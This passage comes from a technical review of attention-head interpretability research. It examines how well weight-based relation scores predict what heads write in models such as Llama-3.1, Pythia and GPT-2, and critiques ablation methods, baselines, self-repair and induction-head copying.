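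Some entries depend heavily on the threshold. If it were 25% instead of 15%, neither Llama model would have a copying head, and only Pythia 6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B would still have last-letter heads. The best last-letter heads in Pythia 12B and Llama-3.1 70B find the right letter for about 38 of 238 words, or 16%. The name-copying results depend much less on the threshold, because even the lowest of the five maxima is more than four times the threshold.

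Suppression can be stronger than promotion. One head in Pythia 12B lowers the name itself more than any other token for every name on the list, while the model's best name-copying head scores 65%. In Llama-3.1 70B, the highest last-letter score for suppression is twice the highest for promotion. Looking only at the highest values in each row would miss these heads.

Elhelo and Geva conclude from the highest scores per relation that different models encode relations to similar degrees. This is fair for names but less convincing for the other relations in the table, because the best copying score ranges from 0.18 to 0.53 across models and the best first-letter score from 0.32 to 0.95. Differences in vocabulary and k make it hard to tell how much of that variation is real.

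Llama-3.1 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights. The value weights are one of the two factors of the OV matrix, so heads in the same group have partly the same OV weights, and Elhelo and Geva found that they often implement the same or similar relations. The fifteen first-letter heads in Llama-3.1 8B may therefore represent fewer than fifteen separate solutions.

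Elhelo and Geva published the peer-reviewed version of their study in July 2025, and the newest models it covers date from 2024. No later study appears to have surveyed these relations in models released in 2025 or 2026, so nobody knows whether the counts hold for current models.

### Comparing the weights with what heads write

To check the scores on text, Elhelo and Geva put each source word into four short templates, such as "This is a document about [word]" and "The story of [word] contains". They avoided giving the model the word by itself because heads treat the first token of a text differently from the rest. They took the vector that each head wrote at the word's position, multiplied it by U and checked whether the target was among the top k tokens. The head's output score is the share of source-target pairs that passed this check.

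None of the templates prompts the model to produce a letter or repeat a word. A model that reads "This is a document about bend" has no reason to produce "b" next, so the test shows whether a head carries out its relation when the text doesn't require it. The test doesn't show whether the model uses the head's output, which Elhelo and Geva tested separately by removing heads.

They measured each output score in two ways: with context, where the head attended wherever it normally would, and without context, where they forced it to attend only to the word's own position. The table gives the correlation between relation scores and output scores across all the heads in a model, first without context and then with it.

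| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B | GPT-2 xl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 0.45 | 0.89 / 0.60 | 0.95 / 0.65 |
| Name copying | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.62 | 0.86 / 0.57 | 0.97 / 0.70 |
| First letter | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.64 | 0.84 / 0.62 | 0.91 / 0.69 |
| Last letter | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.66 / 0.39 | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.61 / 0.20 |

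The two correlations separate two reasons why a head's output on text can differ from what its weights suggest. The version without context still uses the real vector at the word's position, including everything earlier layers have added, so a low correlation there means those additions have changed what the head writes. If the correlation falls only when the head can attend freely, the head is reading from other positions.

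For names in Llama-3.1 8B, neither problem is serious, and the weights predict very well which heads write names. In GPT-2 xl and the Pythia models, the weights predict copying and name copying well without context but much less well with it, which suggests that attention is the problem. They predict last letters poorly in both cases. The correlation for last letters in Llama-3.1 8B is 0.36, so relation scores account for only about 13% of the variation in output scores.

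The bias terms can't explain the drops, because a head's attention shares add up to one and so the value bias contributes the same vector in both versions.

Elhelo and Geva point out that some of the low correlations belong to relations that no head implements fully. This is plausible for last letters in GPT-2 xl, where no head scores above 0.05, so the relation scores vary too little for the output scores to track. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama-3.1 8B the best copying score is lower than the best last-letter score (0.18 against 0.27), yet the correlation with context is twice as high for copying as for last letters.

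For suppression, too, adding context lowers the correlation more for letters than for names. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation for suppressing names is 0.99 without context and 0.95 with it, while the correlation for suppressing first letters falls from 0.78 to 0.41. A head whose weights indicate that it suppresses a word's first letter may therefore do so only in some texts.

### A head that copied names on one prompt but not on another

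Head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small (8.11) shows how the attention problem arises. Its weights give it a relation score of 0.88 for name copying, but its output score was only 0.23 on "This is a document about" followed by a name. When Elhelo and Geva used a prompt that repeats John and Donna after arrows and ends with a new name and an arrow, the output score rose to 0.92.

The weights are the same in both cases, so the change must come from what the head reads. Elhelo and Geva attribute it to how much attention the name receives, which depends on the context. In the first prompt, the name is the last word, so the head would have to attend to its own position. In the second, the natural next word is the name just before the arrow, so a name-copying head has a useful word to attend to. Results from other heads in GPT-2 small support this explanation. Among the name-copying heads outside the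 circuit described by Wang and colleagues, relation scores and output scores had a correlation of 0.94 when Elhelo and Geva restricted attention to the name.

An output score depends on what the head writes for each token as well as how much attention the token receives, so it isn't proportional to the attention on the word. Suppose a head gives the name 5% of its attention and the first token of the text 95%. If the head writes almost nothing when it reads the first token, the name still determines the ranking and the output score stays high, even though the head has little effect on the model. If the head writes a large vector for the first token, the same tokens rank highest for every name and the output score falls sharply. Like the relation score, the output score measures which tokens a head favours but not how much it contributes.

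"Copies names" accurately describes the OV matrix of head 8.11, but on many texts the head doesn't copy names. A fuller description would include when the head attends to names, which depends on the QK matrix. Elhelo and Geva suggest adapting their method to the QK matrix to write prompts that bring out a particular function. Until someone does this, a low output score on a few templates is weak evidence that a head never performs the relation, since a different prompt might have quadrupled the score.

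The choice of template also affects the correlations for whole models. In Pythia 12B, the correlation for name copying with context was 0.38 when "This is a document about" was the only template, compared with 0.57 for the set of four templates. Without context, the correlations were nearly identical, at 0.87 and 0.86. This is consistent with the templates mainly changing where the heads attend.

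### Words that take several tokens

Elhelo and Geva ran the test on longer words with that single template, in GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models. Of the 64 correlations, 53 held up. The other 11 fell by at most 0.13, and none fell below 0.63.

However, a correlation can stay the same because it was low to begin with. For copying in Pythia 6.9B, the correlation was 0.34 for single-token words and 0.32 for longer ones when the head could attend freely. This counts as successful generalisation, but the relation scores were poor predictors in both cases. Without context, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.87, which support the claim much better.

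First letters are the most interesting case because the last token of a long word often doesn't contain the word's first letter. If a tokenizer splits a word into three tokens, a head at the third token can write the first letter only if it attends to the first token or if earlier layers have already moved that information to a later token.

| Model | Without context, single-token words | Without context, longer words | With context, single-token words | With context, longer words |
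|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

With context, the correlation for longer words is higher in all three models, possibly because heads attend more within a word when it has several parts, though the correlations aren't enough to establish this. Heads with high first-letter scores do tend to be the ones that write first letters for words that the method could not look up in M.

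Results for last letters are again mixed. Without context, the correlation in Pythia 6.9B is 0.45 for shorter words and 0.70 for longer ones, perhaps because the last piece of a long word is short, which makes its final letter easier to find. With context, it is 0.44 for both. In Pythia 12B it is about 0.1 for both, so the weights barely predict which heads will write last letters in ordinary text. Elhelo and Geva left last letters out for GPT-2 xl because the relation scores were too small.

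### Early layers and functions that nobody listed

In all the models, most relation heads are in the middle and upper layers. This may be because early heads don't implement such relations, but the method is also less suited to early layers. Multiplying by U captures only a head's direct effect on the output, so if an early head writes something that only later layers can use, its rows in M will look like noise. Elhelo and Geva list this as a limitation. An early head could in principle pass on a word's spelling to later heads and still score zero on both letter relations.

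A list of relations also restricts what a researcher can find. The number of possible groups of tokens is far too large to search, so Elhelo and Geva added a second procedure that doesn't need relations chosen in advance. For each token t, with e_t its embedding, they calculate how much the OV matrix lengthens or shortens the embedding:

$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert e_t\,W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

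They take the 30 tokens with the highest ratio, list the five tokens that the head raises most for each, and ask the language model GPT-4o to describe any pattern. Earlier work had used the largest entries in M, but these tend to belong to tokens with long embeddings and may all come from a few rows. In GPT-2 xl, the sets that the two methods select overlap by only about 1% on average.

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, and between 20% and 60% in the early and last layers. Some of the patterns are similar to copying, such as mapping "water" to "Water". Others map a time period to a longer one, such as month to year or year to decade, and researchers would probably not have thought to look for them.

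Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads. In 80% of cases, they agreed with GPT-4o about whether the head had a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, or about 17% of the sampled heads, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students could not see. If the same holds for all the heads, the share with a real pattern is closer to 45% than to 62%. The students also found fewer patterns in the lower layers, and those they did find were harder to interpret.

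The procedure is useful for finding candidates, but a description based on 30 tokens is only a hypothesis about the rest of the vocabulary. GPT-4o might call a head "word to first letter" because 25 of the tokens that the head transforms most strongly are clear examples. Testing whether the head does the same for ordinary words still requires a list of pairs and a score that anyone can recompute.

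## Removing the heads and measuring what is lost

A head can write the right letter without the model needing it, because other components may supply the same letter or later layers may not use it. Elhelo and Geva tested whether models depend on the high-scoring heads by switching those heads off and counting how many answers the models still got right.

### The prompts and the procedure

This test uses prompts whose correct completion depends on the relation. For copying, the prompt gives three solved examples ("walk-> walk; cat-> cat; water-> water;"), then the test word followed by an arrow. The name prompt has the same format, with two examples, John and Donna. The first-letter prompt spells out two words ("word-> w, o, r, d; cat-> c, a, t;"), and the last-letter prompt spells the same words backwards. After "bend->", the correct next token is "b" in the first-letter prompt and "d" in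 the last-letter prompt.

None of these prompts states the task, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Backward spelling was too hard for most of the models. Elhelo and Geva left out any relation on which a model scored below 0.1 with all its heads in place, and the last-letter relation remains only for Llama-3.1 70B.

For each relation, they ranked a model's heads by relation score and removed the best head, then the best two, and so on. To remove a head, they set its output to zero at the last position of the prompt, the arrow after the test word. They stopped when they had removed every head with a score above zero, when they had removed 150 heads (250 for Llama-3.1 70B), or when accuracy reached zero.

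They made two comparisons. In one, they removed the same number of heads at random from the rest of the model, repeated this five times and averaged the results. In the other, they removed the target relation's heads but tested the model on other relations, as control tasks. A relation could serve as a control if fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads also implemented it and the model's normal accuracy on the two tasks differed by less than 20 percentage points.

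### How far accuracy fell

In the table, the number in brackets is how many heads reach the 15% threshold for the relation. The "random" column gives accuracy on the same task after removing random heads, and the last column gives average accuracy on the control tasks before and after removing the relation's heads.

| Relation | Model | Heads removed | Before | After | Random | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
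| Name copying | Llama-3.1 70B | 205 (14) | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.83 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 70 (3) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.90 |
| | Pythia 12B | 150 (23) | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| | Pythia 6.9B | 143 (27) | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 | none |
| | GPT-2 xl | 133 (71) | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.60 |
| Copying | Llama-3.1 70B | 250 (1) | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.75 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 150 (2) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.91 |
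| | Pythia 12B | 150 (9) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| | Pythia 6.9B | 150 (11) | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.99 | none |
| | GPT-2 xl | 150 (35) | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 | none |
| First letter | Llama-3.1 70B | 250 (19) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.89 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 150 (15) | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.67 |
| | Pythia 12B | 150 (13) | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.74 |
| | Pythia 6.9B | 66 (13) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.85 |
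| | GPT-2 xl | 62 (4) | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04 / 0.15 |
| Last letter | Llama-3.1 70B | 250 (2) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

The results for names are the most convincing. Every model lost most of its ability to repeat a name, and removing random heads did little or no damage except in GPT-2 xl. Where Elhelo and Geva included control tasks, accuracy on them fell by at most 14 points.

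Removing the heads left Llama-3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B hardly able to copy any words, while the other three models still copied more than two thirds of them. In Llama-3.1 70B, scores fell by 22 points on the control tasks and 29 on copying, so most of the damage may not have been specific to copying. Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 xl had no eligible control task for copying, so their results can only be compared with the effect of removing random heads.

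Without these 150 heads, Llama-3.1 8B could extract almost no first letters, but its performance on the control tasks also fell by about 30%, so the heads do more than find first letters. The standard deviation across the five control tasks was 0.33, so the damage was very uneven. Scores of 0.95 on three tasks and 0.25 on two, for example, would give roughly the reported average and spread.

Llama-3.1 70B still gave 92% of first letters correctly without the 250 removed heads, which include all 19 of its first-letter heads, one with a relation score of 0.95. Its accuracy on last letters fell by 16 points, twice as much as on first letters, although no head in the model scores above 0.16 for last letters. A high relation score is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on a head.

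One reason may be that 250 heads are only 5% of the 70B model, whereas 150 heads are 15% of the 8B model. But this can't be the only reason, because removing 118 heads from the 70B model cut its accuracy on capitals from 0.84 to 0.29. The model may also pick out the first letter at an earlier position in the prompt, which this ablation leaves untouched, or other components may make up for the loss.

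### Two copying heads and 150 removed heads

Elhelo and Geva say that removing "all the heads implementing a certain operation" substantially impairs the model. Only two heads in Llama-3.1 8B pass their 15% threshold for implementing copying, yet they removed 150 of the model's 1,024 heads. For extracting first letters, they removed ten times as many heads as pass the threshold.

Most of the removed heads qualified with much lower scores. A single hit gives a score above zero, so a head could be in the ranking for copying because it copies one word out of 450. If the tokens in every row of M were in random order, about 46 heads in Llama-3.1 8B and about 230 in Llama-3.1 70B would have a first-letter score above zero by chance, given that 25 places count as a hit. Ranking puts the strong heads first, but the lowest-ranked heads in a set of 250 may include many with no real connection to the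 relation.

Llama-3.1 8B still repeats words almost perfectly with 150 random heads removed, but almost never with these 150 removed, so at least some of these heads matter for copying. The results don't show which ones, and the two heads above the threshold could account for all of the drop in copying or none of it.

When removing a group of heads lowers accuracy, it is hard to tell how much each head contributed, because accuracy depends on which token comes first, not on how far ahead it is. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 6 logits, and each of ten heads contributes 1 logit to that lead. Removing any five heads changes no answers, but removing seven makes every answer wrong. A researcher who tests the heads one at a time will conclude that none of them matters, and one who removes them cumulatively will be tempted to credit the seventh.

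Removing far fewer heads can also have an effect. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered Llama-3.1 8B's performance on those problems by about 41% and on a set of general tasks by 1%. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by 6%. This test measured mathematics, not copying, but it used the same model as the copying test that removed 150 heads.

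### What to compare the loss with

Elhelo and Geva don't mention matching the random heads to the relation heads by layer. Relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, while a random set drawn from the whole model is spread across all layers. If all 150 copying heads were in the upper half of Llama-3.1 8B, removing them would take 29% of that half's heads, whereas removing a random set would take about 15% from each half. Some of the difference between the effects of removing each set could then come from where the heads are rather than what they do. This gap is common. The standard random sets in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) also match the number of heads removed but not their layers.

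Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, measured how much it matters to match comparison heads by layer in GPT-2 small. The model read four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn on half of the examples, picked the five whose removal did the most damage, and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for heads drawn at random from the whole model and 0.051 for heads drawn from the same layers as the chosen five. Matching by layer nearly doubled the comparison figure, but the average for the chosen heads was still far higher.

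Huang's five heads did worse on specificity. Removing them also hurt an unrelated arithmetic task, and the extra damage to copying was 0.139. Random sets of heads matched or exceeded that figure often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the extra damage fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. So the loss from removing heads can replicate on new examples and exceed both kinds of random control without showing that the heads matter for copying in particular. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model, the specificity test was clearly positive.

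Elhelo and Geva report losses as percentages of the starting accuracy, which exaggerates changes from a low baseline. For Pythia 12B, the largest loss they report on control tasks is 33%, for a task where accuracy fell from 0.03 to 0.02. Accuracy on the control tasks for comparatives (such as "big" to "bigger") fell much further, from 0.92 to 0.63, but this counts as a loss of only 32%. In GPT-2 xl, accuracy on the control task for first letters rose by 250%, from 0.04 to 0.15.

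The first-letter test in GPT-2 xl cannot show whether the removed heads matter for extracting first letters, because the model was right on only 18% of words before they were removed. Going by the letter counts of Solso and colleagues, a model that always answered "s" would be right on about 11%. The fall from 18% to 16% is a difference of about five words, and accuracy had little room to fall even if the removed heads did all of the model's first-letter extraction.

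A very high baseline can also be misleading, because accuracy can stay at 1.00 after random heads are removed even if the model has become much less certain of its answers. If the right token's lead shrinks from 6 logits to 1 after random removals and to −1 after removing the relation heads, accuracy will be 100% in the first case and zero in the second, although the two removals did similar damage. Huang recommends measuring the log-probability of the right answer instead, since this changes even when the top token doesn't.

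Elhelo and Geva tested the models on the same word lists they had used to rank the heads, whereas Huang held some words back for the final test. Reusing the lists is less of a problem than it would be if they had ranked the heads by how much damage removing them causes, because the relation scores come from the weights.

### What it means to remove a head

Setting a head's output to zero removes more than the head's information about the current word. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average over some reference texts and a deviation from that average, which depends on the input. Replacing the output with the average removes only the deviation. Zeroing the output also removes the average, which later layers may rely on as a kind of constant. The paper therefore treats a large loss after zeroing only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output.

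Zeroing heads and replacing them with their averages can give similar results in practice. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, replacing the five mathematics heads with their averages cut performance on GSM8K by 36%, compared with 41% for zeroing them. Elhelo and Geva zeroed up to 250 heads at once, and the missing averages add up, so the result for five heads may not carry over.

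Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, raise a deeper objection, which is that a researcher who uses a standard replacement doesn't control how much signal it removes. They worked with single neurons and with pairs of prompts, one containing a true statement and the other a false one. If a neuron's activation is a on the prompt being tested and a′ on its partner, then m is the midpoint of the two and Δ is a′ − a. Any replacement value v corresponds to a dose:

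$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2\,(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the opposite prompt. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 2 and Δ is −2, so replacing the activation on the true statement with zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron beyond its normal value for a false statement. If the two activations were 3 and −3, zero would be exactly neutral. Replacing the activation with its average is nearly neutral over a balanced set of prompts, but not for every pair.

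Letters have no natural opposites, unlike true and false, so this scale doesn't transfer directly to the MAPS tests. Zero may still be just as far from neutral in those tests.

The position of the ablation also matters. Elhelo and Geva zeroed heads only at the final arrow, so a head could still extract the first letter at "bend" and leave it in the residual stream there, and another head could then carry it to the arrow. This may be why Llama-3.1 70B still spelled so well. The ablation also tested a different position from the earlier check on running text, which measured what heads write at the word itself. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* zeroes heads at every position, so an ablated head cannot write the letter earlier in the prompt. On the MAPS prompts, however, this would also disrupt how the model processes the worked examples, and accuracy might fall because the model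 could no longer identify the task.

Removing a head can do indirect harm by changing where later heads attend. A researcher can separate this from the loss of what the head wrote by freezing all the attention shares when removing the head, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) used both this method and ordinary ablation, with similar results, though the two might differ more on other tasks. Elhelo and Geva let later attention change freely.

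Finally, the code has to remove a head's output before it is mixed with the others. Transformer implementations usually join the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiply them by one large matrix. Each head has its own slice of numbers before this multiplication, but afterwards every number combines contributions from all the heads. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice after the mixing. On the copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from the correct method, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

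### Self-repair

Even a well-designed ablation can understate a head's contribution, because components in later layers behave differently once the head is gone, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

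Each layer's importance was measured in two ways. The first translated the layer's output into token scores to see how much it directly raised the score of the model's top answer. The second replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the answer's score fell. For most layers and prompts, the second figure was smaller than the first. It should have been at least as large, because replacing a layer's output also deprives later layers of information they may use.

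To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct contribution of every later layer before and after the ablation. In their examples, when they disabled one layer of attention heads, the heads in a slightly later layer contributed much more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. These changes only partly compensated for the ablation, and on average the answer's score still fell. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so the effect doesn't depend on training a network to work with missing parts.

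Removing a head can hide its importance when later parts of the model compensate for the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer. When a researcher removes it, a later head raises its contribution from 0.5 to 2, and an MLP that was subtracting 1.5 now subtracts only 0.5. These changes restore 2.5 of the 3 lost, so the researcher sees a loss of 0.5 and concludes that the head hardly matters, although it normally supplies most of the answer's score.

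Researchers disagree about why other components appear to compensate when a head is removed, an effect called self-repair. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda attributed it partly to layer normalization and partly to a few MLP neurons, and considered a single mechanism unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is a single mechanism and that nothing is being repaired. In their view, some components always oppose the signal from an earlier component, in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like compensation.

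Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in steps to test whether later components act as backups or simply oppose the signal. Backups should do nothing until the signal becomes weak, while the contributions of components that oppose it should change along a straight line. Of the 81 neurons and similar units they examined in four models, 68 changed steadily with the signal, 52 by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. In the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the John and Mary sentence, seven of the ten heads they could test also changed steadily with the signal, all by opposing it.

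This is good evidence that some apparent repair is the easing of opposition that existed before the ablation. But it comes mostly from true-or-false judgments, and from units chosen because their weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so it doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. Under either account, a small loss after an ablation is weak evidence that a head does little.

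Self-repair could therefore explain why Llama-3.1 70B lost so few first letters, but not why other models lost so many. It also gives Elhelo and Geva a reason to remove large sets of heads. A backup head with the same relation in its weights will also appear in the ranking, so a large enough set will include it. But such a set also includes heads with other functions, as the damage to the control tasks in Llama-3.1 8B suggests.

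### Heads that attend to the right word without affecting the answer

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) found heads that seem useful but make no measurable difference. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, they examined how translation models choose words that depend on earlier sentences. In German, for example, the translation of "it" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. The models had to give the correct translation a higher probability than versions in which that word was different.

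Maka and colleagues changed the share of attention that a head gives to a chosen word, rather than removing the head, and kept the rest of its attention in the same proportions. In EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual model, they selected two heads that give a lot of attention to words relevant to the choice and varied that attention in steps from 1% to 99%. If the heads were already working as well as possible, accuracy should have dropped when this attention was reduced below its normal level and levelled off when it was raised above it. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either case.

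The method does affect other heads, so the two unresponsive heads can't be explained by a technique that never changes anything. Forcing one head to attend almost entirely to a relevant word raised the same model's accuracy on German pronouns by 3.6 points, from a baseline of 83%.

Maka and colleagues suggest that other heads attend to the same words and that the model can do without any one of them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing several of these heads together. The heads may instead attend to the right word but write nothing useful for this choice. Maka and colleagues also counted correct choices, which can hide a change in confidence. For that reason, they switched to the difference between the two names' logits when they tried their method on the John and Mary task, which the model got right 99.9% of the time.

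The study complements the first-letter result in Llama-3.1 70B. In one case the heads attend to the right word, and in the other their weights favour the right letter, but in both the model hardly depends on the heads for its answer.

### A test that could single out the heads

Copying in Llama-3.1 8B is a good case for a stricter test. The test would first remove only the two heads above the threshold, then continue down the ranking and plot performance against the number of heads removed. Elhelo and Geva's procedure already follows these steps, but their tables report only the performance after the last removal. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) plots such curves for heads involved in learning from examples in a prompt.

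If removing the first few heads causes most of the loss in performance, the high-scoring heads matter and the rest of the 150 are largely irrelevant. A steady decline would mean that copying is spread over many heads. If performance holds for the first fifty heads and then collapses, either the early heads had backups or the relation score ranks the heads badly. The plot should show log-probability as well as accuracy, because accuracy can collapse suddenly while log-probability falls steadily, as in the example of the ten heads.

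Each point on the curve needs random sets with the same number of heads from the same layers. In Llama-3.1, groups of neighbouring heads share value weights, so the random sets should also take heads from the same number of groups. Five random sets are too few to detect small differences. By the p-value formula Huang uses, the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if removing the relation heads does more damage than removing any of the five sets. With 99 sets, it can be as low as 0.01.

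The most demanding control task is the one most similar to the task being tested. For name-copying heads, that is copying ordinary words, with the same arrows and number of examples in the prompt. If removing the heads also stops the model from repeating "walk", the heads aren't specific to names. Elhelo and Geva's rule for choosing controls tends to exclude this comparison, because similar relations often share heads. That overlap is part of what the researcher wants to know, so it is a reason to report both results side by side.

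Last letters would be the natural comparison for first letters, but most of these models can't spell backwards. The existing prompt can be used to test second letters instead, which is easier. After "bend-> b," the right continuation is "e", so the researcher can remove the first-letter heads at that point and see whether the model still gives "e". If it does, and if removing the same heads one step earlier stops it from giving "b", the heads supply first letters in particular. If the removal prevents both letters, the heads may be needed for spelling in general, or simply for writing a single letter.

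## Heads that copy any word

In the tests described so far, a model counts as copying if it outputs a word that was in its input. It can do this by moving a token unchanged, by moving a word's meaning and then converting that meaning back into a word, or by continuing a sequence it has already read. A head that helps with one of these may be useless for another, so removing a set of "copying heads" can ruin performance on one copying task without affecting another.

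### A test that needs no word list

Elhage and colleagues traced copying to the OV matrix. They say a head copies if attending to a token raises that token's own score. These effects lie on the diagonal of the table M, which translates a head's weights into tokens.

To sum up a whole head in one number, they used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M is a weighted mix of tokens that the head returns as the same mix, multiplied by a number called the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, the head raises the mix it reads, and if it is negative, the head lowers it. The summary divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their sizes:

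$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

It equals 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. The table shows three invented heads in a model with only two tokens, "cat" and "water".

| Head | Effect of reading "cat" | Effect of reading "water" | Eigenvalues | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat +2, water +1 | cat +1, water +2 | 3 and 1 | 1.0 |
| B | cat +1, water +2 | cat +2, water +1 | 3 and −1 | 0.5 |
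| C | cat +5, water +12 | cat −1, water −2 | 2 and 1 | 1.0 |

Head A copies, so if it reads more "cat" than "water", it also writes more "cat" than "water". Head B swaps the two tokens, and its negative eigenvalue reflects this. Head C gets a perfect summary even though it always ranks the other token above the one it reads, so its relation score for copying with k = 1 would be zero.

Head C can pass because the eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to the sum of its diagonal. The top of the fraction is therefore the net amount by which tokens raise themselves, so a large increase for "cat" can hide a decrease for "water". The relation score has the opposite weakness, since it uses only ranks and ignores the size of each effect.

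The eigenvalue test covers the whole vocabulary, so nobody has to choose which words to test. It also takes little compute, because a head in GPT-2 xl can write along only 64 dimensions, and so at most 64 of M's roughly 50,000 eigenvalues are nonzero. But the test gives only one number for the whole vocabulary, so it can't distinguish a head that copies everything weakly from one that copies a few hundred names strongly.

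Negative eigenvalues are also ambiguous. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that attend mainly to the current token and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues. They suggest these heads may delete information that later layers no longer need. Such a head would look like a suppression head in M, even if its main effect is to free space in the residual stream.

### Induction heads

The eigenvalue test covers only what a head writes. To copy a sequence, the model must also find the right place to read from, which it does with induction heads. Suppose a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The word has already appeared once in the text, and the model has just read "w" for the second time.

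1. When the model read the word the first time, a head in an early layer attended from "ax" to the token before it. It added a record to the vector at "ax" that "w" came just before.
2. At the second "w", the induction head's QK matrix compares the current token with these records. The record at "ax" matches, so the head attends to "ax".
3. The head's OV matrix copies what it reads, which raises the score of "ax" as the next token.

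This takes two attention layers, because the induction head depends on information that a head in an earlier layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues show that a head in a one-layer model can choose where to attend based only on the current token and the candidate token themselves, so it can't look for "the token that came after w".

Only the last of these steps appears in M. An induction head and a head that always copies the preceding word could have the same OV matrix and relation score but help the model predict different texts.

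Huang's ablation task, in which the model reads four words and then the first three again, is a pure induction task. Elhelo and Geva's copying prompt instead ends with a new word and an arrow ("bend->"). A simple induction head at the last arrow would attend to the words that followed earlier arrows and make them more likely. In the solved examples these are "walk", "cat" and "water", but the correct answer is "bend".

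To answer "bend", the model has to read the word before the arrow. A head might attend to the preceding word and copy it regardless of the examples. The model might also infer from the examples that the same word appears on both sides of each arrow, and complete this more abstract pattern. A head with a copying OV matrix could write the word in either case. If removing heads lowers accuracy, the model may have lost the ability to write the word, to find it or to recognise the pattern. Removing simple induction heads could even raise accuracy, since they promote the wrong words.

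Context also affects whether a model repeats a word. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, tested 12 models on sentences ending "France or Spain or Germany or". The models generally preferred "France" as the next word if an earlier sentence linked France to two different plans, such as a philosophy program and a mathematics program, but not after a plain list of the same countries. Most models with fewer than about 400 million parameters did worse.

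Boguraev and colleagues then moved the vector at one "France" into another prompt. The vector from the "France" in "France or Spain for physics" made "physics" a more likely continuation, and the vector from the "France" linked to mathematics did the same for "math". They argue that induction heads use this contextual information to choose which occurrence to copy.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

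Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models have two sets of heads for continuing repeated text. Token-level induction heads copy one token at a time, as in the steps above, while concept-level induction heads copy a whole word or name as a unit of meaning.

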